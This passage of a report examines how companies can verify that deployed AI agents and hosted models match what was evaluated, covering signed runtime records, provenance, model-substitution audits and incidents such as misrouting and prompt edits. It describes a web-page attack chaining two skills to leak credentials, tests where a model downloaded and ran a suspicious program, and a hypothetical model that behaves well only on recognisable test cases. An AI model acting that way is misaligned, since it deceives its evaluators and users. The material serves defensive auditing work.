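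Neither layer checks whether an agent has the abilities listed on its card. If the refund assistant's card lists examining receipts, both checks can pass even if the assistant has never examined one. Red Hat is working on capability checks separately and presents all of this as development work, not a supported product.

### TRACE and what an agent "actually did"

An agent card describes an agent before it starts work. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for signed records of a running agent. OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance of TRACE. The announcement also assigned the technical work to CoSAI, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention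 of CoSAI.

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* page includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments:

| Field | Sample content | What a verifier still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a digest of its weights | Who computed the digest |
| Runtime | The measurement of an AMD TEE | Which software has that measurement |
| Policy | A digest of the rules, in "enforce" mode | Whether the rules are good ones |
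| Data class | Confidential | Who classified the data |
| Tool transcript | A digest and a count of three calls | What the calls were and what the tools did |
| Build provenance | SLSA level 2, with the builder's address | Who assessed the builder |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", from a named verifier | Why to trust that verifier |

The model field is the least convincing. Claude's weights are secret, so Anthropic would have to supply the digest. A hardware-backed signature would show that the software in the TEE recorded that digest, but not that the corresponding weights produced the replies.

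The project's reference software is a gateway called cMCP, described in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026). The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which runs in a TEE. The gateway checks each call against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it, and adds an entry to a log. The TEE's hardware report covers the policy's digest. With ordinary software, nobody can be sure that the policy on disk is the one that ran, as PyPI's *cMCP* page notes. The gateway normally signs one record per session, but users can configure it to sign one per call.

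Suppose the assistant asks pay.example to refund $40 on order 1182. A TRACE record can show that the request reached the gateway and that the approved policy allowed it. It can't show that pay.example refunded the $40, because the evidence stops at the gateway, and covering the tool server is future work. If the runtime also lets the assistant run shell commands directly, those commands never reach the gateway and leave no entry. The records therefore support a narrower claim than the one made by OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, who said that widespread use of TRACE would let people control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did".

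The record also can't show that the customer deserved the refund. Mboizi (2026) notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, and doesn't record the model's internal reasoning. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, is more careful than Fulkerson and acknowledges that attestation doesn't show that a policy is the right one.

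OPAQUE has a commercial interest in how people use the format. Siddique proposes a model in which anyone could produce records for free and a business, much like a certificate authority, would vouch for them at scale. He concedes that this could concentrate power, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer. cMCP can run without protected hardware, so a verifier has to check that a record came from a real TEE. According to Kainan and Hershman, version 0.2 of TRACE was still a draft in October.

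A separate draft standard, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), defines a more detailed signed format that covers an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. It could help investigators work out why an agent made a mistake, but using it for the refund assistant would also mean storing customers' conversations.

### Connecting a result to the agent's work

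TRACE describes a session but doesn't connect it to the commit or release it produced. In Kainan and Hershman's agentic process evidence, the subject of the attestation is the outcome, such as a commit. The predicate lists the digests of the session logs behind that outcome, along with the models, the tools, an accountable owner and, optionally, the names of human reviewers.

One of their examples, a support agent, is close to the refund assistant. It reads a ticket and an order, applies the company's policy, and resolves the case or passes it on. There is no commit, so the attestation's subject is the support case or the session log. If pay.example later reported a break-in, the refund company could search the logs for pay.example's server and find every affected ticket.

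The search would find only the sessions the company had captured. A logging program can listen to events from the runtime, read the runtime's transcript, or sit between the agent and its tools, but each method misses whatever doesn't pass through it. Kainan and Hershman therefore treat missing evidence as a failure. They also keep the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach so that it can't alter the record of its actions. They have described these components but have not yet reported how they perform in use.

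Even a complete record doesn't settle whether to act on the result. Koch separates several conditions that people tend to merge. The evidence has to exist, be complete, support the particular claim, and apply to the current artifact and policy. Only then can it count towards approval, and somebody with authority still has to approve the action. Koch also limits each source to the facts it is able to establish:

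trusted properties = claimed properties ∩ properties the source can establish

The symbol ∩ means only the items that appear on both lists. A TRACE record could help establish that the approved policy was loaded, but not that a refund was justified, whatever its author wrote in it. Using a different prompt doesn't make a second AI review organisationally independent. If a claim passes one test and fails another, the pass doesn't cancel the failure.

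Koch also proposes that each piece of evidence list the kinds of change that would make it out of date. A new tool description could invalidate a test of the assistant's behaviour but not the provenance of its runtime code. If nobody knows what a result depends on, the company has to repeat more tests. Software checks everything again just before the action, in case someone has changed the artifact or withdrawn the approval. Koch's tests show that a program can apply these rules, but don't yet show that the rules prevent failures in practice.

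### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Gandhi and colleagues give an example of two skills that would each pass a reasonable review. A backup skill copies login keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service, on the assumption that they are only diagnostic logs. A malicious web page could get an agent to run the first skill and then the second, which would publish the credentials. Both skills would still have valid signatures and clean scans.

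Skills can also affect each other without sharing files. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes how a reassuring security report from one skill can make a dangerous later step seem legitimate, and how an agent can mistake advice for approval.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often such combinations might arise on ClawHub. They defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 had none of these combinations on their own. Those 651 skills form

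651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs

and in 22.25% of the pairs, the two skills together had a forbidden combination. Most of these were false alarms. When a human reviewer checked 200 of the flagged cases with help from two language models, the results implied that about 18% were real risks. With an additional assumption about how the risks overlap, that comes to roughly 4% of all pairs. An agent with ten skills has 45 pairs, so if someone chose ten of these individually safe skills at random, the set would contain about two risky pairs on average.

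Gandhi and colleagues used a stricter test, tracing how data could move from one skill to another and building a working attack for each finding. Among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, they found two dangerous combinations. One connected a skill that retrieves conversation history to another that posts on Slack, and the other exposed a login token. The two studies examined different skills, but the difference in their results suggests that far fewer combinations are exploitable than Wang and colleagues' estimate implies. Gandhi and colleagues may also have missed some.

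An agent's behavior also depends on its model. Wang and colleagues tested whether three Claude models would download and run a suspicious program when the installed skills made this possible. Haiku 4.5 tried to download it in all 39 direct trials and ran it in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, models complied most often with no skills installed, so the skills weren't what made them comply, but skills can expand what a compliant model is able to do. A clean result for a set of skills may not hold after the company changes the model.

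A scan for these risks should therefore cover the whole configuration. The refund company could give a scanner its list of parts and ask for a signed result for the digest c37e10.... When an employee installs the translation skill, the digest changes and the old result no longer applies. Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond per installation, so the company could run it every time, but it would find only the ten combinations it was written to detect.

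## Is the deployed system the one that was evaluated?

Suppose evals.example has signed a good result for Refund 1.0, and the refund company now buys the assistant as a hosted service instead of running it. To apply that result to the answers its customers get, the company needs five premises:

1. The evaluation record identifies exactly what the evaluators tested.
2. Every change since the test is on record, and none of them removed the property that the evaluators measured.
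3. The provider's server loaded the model on record.
4. Every customer's request goes to that server.
5. The prompts, tools, settings and safeguards around the model match those in the test, or the differences don't matter.

If the company is 95% sure of each of the five premises, and the risks of error are unrelated, it can be only about 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If any premise is false, the company can no longer cite the evaluation as evidence that the assistant is safe, though the assistant may still be safe.

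| Premise | Best evidence | Whom the company trusts | What remains if the premise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record | The evaluators' attestation, with digests of the model and its configuration | The evaluators, plus the developer if the weights are secret | A result for a product name, which may cover several versions |
| Recorded, harmless changes | Provenance for each change, and a new test after it | Whoever made the change and whoever repeated the test | A valid result for the old version, and perhaps a list of what to test again |
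| Right model loaded | A hardware report that covers the weights | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | The provider's word, and tests of its answers |
| Right server reached | Encryption to a key in the hardware report, or a signed record with each reply | The chip maker and the author of the client software | A result that applies to an unknown share of replies |
| Matching surroundings | A configuration digest from the running system | The operator, unless the hardware report covers the digest | Evidence about the model in a different setting |

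### The version that people voted on

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed this was the model Meta had released. When they tried the public version, they noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on LMArena.

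In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena described the entry as a customized model that Meta had optimized for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. Several older models, including GPT-4o, outscored the public version.

The leaderboard entry was accurate, since the model's name included the word "Experimental". People mistakenly applied the result to the public model, and Meta had not made the difference clear. A digest in the entry would have let anyone who had downloaded the public weights detect the mismatch, though Meta would have had to supply the digest. The votes were still evidence about the experimental model, so the remedy was to repeat the comparison with the public one.

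### Faults between the weights and the reply

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the faults to the serving infrastructure alone, so a digest of the weights would presumably have matched that of the evaluated model throughout.

From 5 August, one fault misrouted about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, sending them to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

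Agents send many requests for each task, so a low error rate per request can still affect many users. At 0.8%, someone who sends 50 requests has about a one-in-three chance of at least one error, if the errors are independent. Here they weren't, because once a user's request reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had much worse service than the average suggests. The misrouted share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

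The other two faults affected how the servers picked each word. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

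A hardware report could have shown that the servers were running new software, but not that the software was faulty. An evaluator who tested the same software at a quiet hour, with smaller batches, might have missed the compiler bug. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

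### Requests that go to another model

Providers also redirect requests on purpose. In March 2026, ChatGPT's menu for paying subscribers stopped listing model names and offered three modes instead. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* reports that ChatGPT now chooses the model more often, based on the complexity of the prompt and other factors. Two people who see the same screen may therefore get answers from different models. Users can turn off automatic switching, but only in a settings menu that most never open.

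Safety systems can redirect requests as well. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page warns developers that requests resembling risky cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 instead of the model they selected, though OpenAI expects this to affect very little traffic. This fallback deceives nobody, but an evaluation of the main model doesn't cover the fallback model. The refund company would need a result for each model that might answer, and a label on each reply naming the model that produced it.

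Such labels depend on the provider's honesty and on its software working properly. In a 2026 forum thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, users reported selecting GPT-5.6 Sol but receiving data from OpenAI's servers that indicated GPT-5.5-mini. These reports are not findings by OpenAI. If the data had indicated GPT-5.6 Sol, the users would have had little evidence of a mismatch except the quality of the answers.

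### Changes around an unchanged model

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process.

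Editing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so checking the weights' digest would not have detected the edit. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, adding checks on employees' edits and setting up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can review the published prompt, but someone with access to the live prompt could edit it without changing the public copy. To detect that, the running system would have to report a digest of the prompt it had loaded, ideally from inside a TEE.

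Ordinary product decisions can have a similar effect. Three changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful until the fix on 10 April.
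- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic confirmed that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. So the right model was loaded and requests were reaching it, but the product still differed from the one tested earlier. A configuration digest that covered the runtime code, the prompt and the effort setting would have changed each time. Customers could then have seen that the product had changed before anyone knew that it was worse.

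Some safeguards are harder to notice. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, described a new restriction. Willison (2026) points out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the restriction made Claude less effective on requests about building frontier language models, and that the user was not told. An evaluator who tested this skill through the public service would have measured the model and the restriction together, and might have underestimated the model.

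After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. In the revised system card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model instead. Evaluators can account for this if they record which replies came from the Opus model.

### Identical weights, different behaviour

Even honest providers get different answers from the same weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two open models. They set every system to pick the most probable token each time, which in theory removes randomness. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. Cai and colleagues suspect the mismatches come from differences in software and in how GPUs round numbers.

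Small differences like these may not matter for refunds. A model that can distinguish a test from real use is more worrying, because it can pass the evaluation and still behave badly with customers. Suppose every order number in the evaluators' test begins with 000, and the refund model has learned to apply the policy strictly to those orders and loosely to all others. The digest matches, the server loads the right file, every request reaches it and the prompts are identical. All five premises are true, but the test result doesn't apply to real orders, because their numbers don't begin with 000.

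A digest does not address this problem, because it identifies the weights, and the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the model treats test cases and real cases alike. Evaluators can make this assumption more plausible by using real tickets with the names removed, running the test through the live product, and comparing the test results with later refunds.

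None of this would be enough for a model that is good at recognizing tests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss how to prove that a test has brought out a model's full ability even if the model or its developer is trying to hide it. They think such a proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

A provider can recognise tests too. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that detects well-known benchmark questions, answers them with the advertised model and uses a cheaper model for everything else. A signed, hardware-backed record with every reply would expose the substitution.

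### Testing a hosted model from outside

Few providers offer such records, so researchers have tried to identify a model from its replies alone. Cai and colleagues tested several methods on quantized models, which a provider might substitute to save money.

Researchers trained text classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies. Across four models, two kinds of 8-bit copy and four classifiers, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same method had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU benchmark at its original precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a provider can change the answer with a system prompt.

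A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy compares two collections of replies:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the provider, y and y′ are replies from a trusted copy, k is the number of positions where two replies have the same token, and E is the average over many pairs. If the provider's replies and the trusted copy's replies come from the same model, they are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The test sometimes detected a large model's 8-bit copy when every request went to that copy. When only 20% of requests did, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false-alarm rate for an honest provider. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when the provider diverted every request.

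Comparing token probabilities works better, but the provider has to disclose them and the auditor needs the original weights. Even then, the probabilities vary slightly between GPU types and software versions.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the advertised model. Honest providers also alter a model's replies, for instance by changing its temperature (how much randomness goes into each word), penalising repeated words or adding a system prompt. These settings tend to shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that look odd for the advertised one. The test uses this difference:

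1. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. The auditor's own copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each reply is.
3. The auditor finds the temperature at which the surprise scores for the whole batch add up as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
4. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many.

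The score for one reply is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where s is the surprisal of a token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, σ² is the variance, and both sums run over all the tokens. Suppose that at ten points in a reply, the model would write "approve" with 90% probability and "deny" with 10%. A reply with one "deny" scores exactly 0, because that is what the model would produce on average. A reply with four scores about 3.2, so it counts as odd.

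Mei and colleagues generated honest replies under 16 to 19 plausible settings to decide how many odd replies are too many. They set the limit so that at least 95% of honest batches stayed within it under every setting. For short replies from one model, the limit was 7 odd replies in 200.

They then tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest. It wrongly flagged each of them in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. To measure detection, they mixed real replies from cheaper models into genuine ones. The following rates are for 200 requests, with 10% diverted:

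| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected, short replies | Detected, longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
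| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised detection of the outside provider's version from 33% to 62% on short replies. The extra requests didn't help with longer replies from the developer's version, which the test detected at most 7% of the time even when the provider diverted a quarter of all requests.

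The test also treats some quantized copies as honest, because their settings are among those that define the limit. A provider could therefore replace the file the evaluators tested with one of these compressed copies and usually pass. But a service that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with longer ones, so an alarm can mean that the prompt has changed rather than the model.

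*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs some cooperation from the provider. Before the service opens, an auditor trains a small adapter for each model that makes the model use a secret set of words slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor later checks whether a summary contains enough of those words for the model the provider claims to be using. The signal is in the summary, so the answer stays unchanged. But if the provider generates the two separately, it could use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

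### Combining outside tests with signed evidence

Outside tests can check the whole path from the customer's request to the reply, including any routing before a request reaches a protected server. They also work without the provider's help. An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes up to eight minutes on one GPU, so the refund company could run one every month if its model's weights are public.

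A pass means only that the test found no difference, and an alarm doesn't prove that the provider cheated. At the worst false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest provider would have a 58% chance of at least one alarm in a year of independent monthly audits. After an alarm, the company should repeat the test with more requests and ask the provider for its deployment records.

A signed statement of the provider's actual settings can make the statistical test stricter. Providers rarely disclose their settings, so API-TAIL has to allow for many possible ones, and each extra setting can raise the number of odd replies it must accept. With a signed statement, the auditor could set the limit for the stated settings alone. The signature would also establish what the provider had promised, so the provider couldn't later excuse a mismatch by claiming to have used a different temperature.

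### Proving the same model at every stage

Scher and Thiergart propose a stronger check, which they designed for countries that want to verify an agreement about AI. It would follow one model from training to evaluation and deployment:

1. Inspectors rerun parts of the training and compare the digest of the resulting weights with the digest of the weights in use.
2. During the evaluation, a TEE hashes the weights and the code that runs them, then signs the digests with a key in the chip.
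3. During deployment, another TEE does the same, and the inspectors compare the two reports.

*Attestable Audits* links evaluation to deployment in a similar way but, unlike this proposal, doesn't cover training. Scher and Thiergart rated this proposal's feasibility as medium and expected it to take one to four years from November 2024. They considered the problem solved in principle, but doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a government that wanted to cheat.

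NVIDIA's protected mode previously worked on only one H100 at a time. A TEE can now span eight newer GPUs, which removes that obstacle, but the physical attacks of 2025 have strengthened the doubts about security. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern deployed models and found none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. The refund company faces a less capable adversary, a provider that might want to save money, so the same hardware would give it more assurance.

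AFTUNE, the spot-check system by Jin and colleagues, also covers fine-tuning, so it could connect that stage to deployment. The provider publishes a digest of the base model, and the customer chooses small blocks of the training to check, such as four layers over three steps. The customer can then check replies against the digest of the finished model. An evaluator could connect its evaluation to the same model by using that digest as the subject of its attestation.

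### Exact identity or a new evaluation

Hosted models change so often that requiring the deployed model to be exactly the one tested can seem the wrong goal. A six-week outside evaluation might finish after the tested version is out of service. A company that insisted on the tested version would also miss later security fixes. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest secure records that could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes.

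Counting changes isn't enough, because even a small change can matter. One line in a system prompt made Claude Code measurably worse, and a small edit to the weights can add a back door. A better reply to the objection is that each change should trigger a new evaluation.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, without changing its name. The first version was 22 days old. OpenAI published new test results the same day, and Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the update gave shorter answers but made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. A customer who relied on the model's name and the earlier results would have expected better answers than the new version gave.

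New tests have to be sensitive enough to detect the damage. Anthropic tested its length limit for several weeks before adding it to Claude Code and found no problem. Only a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% drop. Anthropic now promises to run a wide range of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Small losses take a lot of testing to find. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks, and an update lowers that rate by three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester needs about

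2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,400 tasks

for each version. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce the number, but few companies could repeat even a smaller test for every edit. The refund company could instead decide in advance which changes need which tests. A corrected typo in the prompt might need a hundred routine tickets, while a new model would need the full evaluation.

This approach still depends on exact identity, because the company can't test a change it doesn't know about. When the digest changes, the company needs to test again. It also needs to compare each new version with the one the evaluators originally approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a one-point loss each time, the system could lose ten points over ten updates without failing a test.
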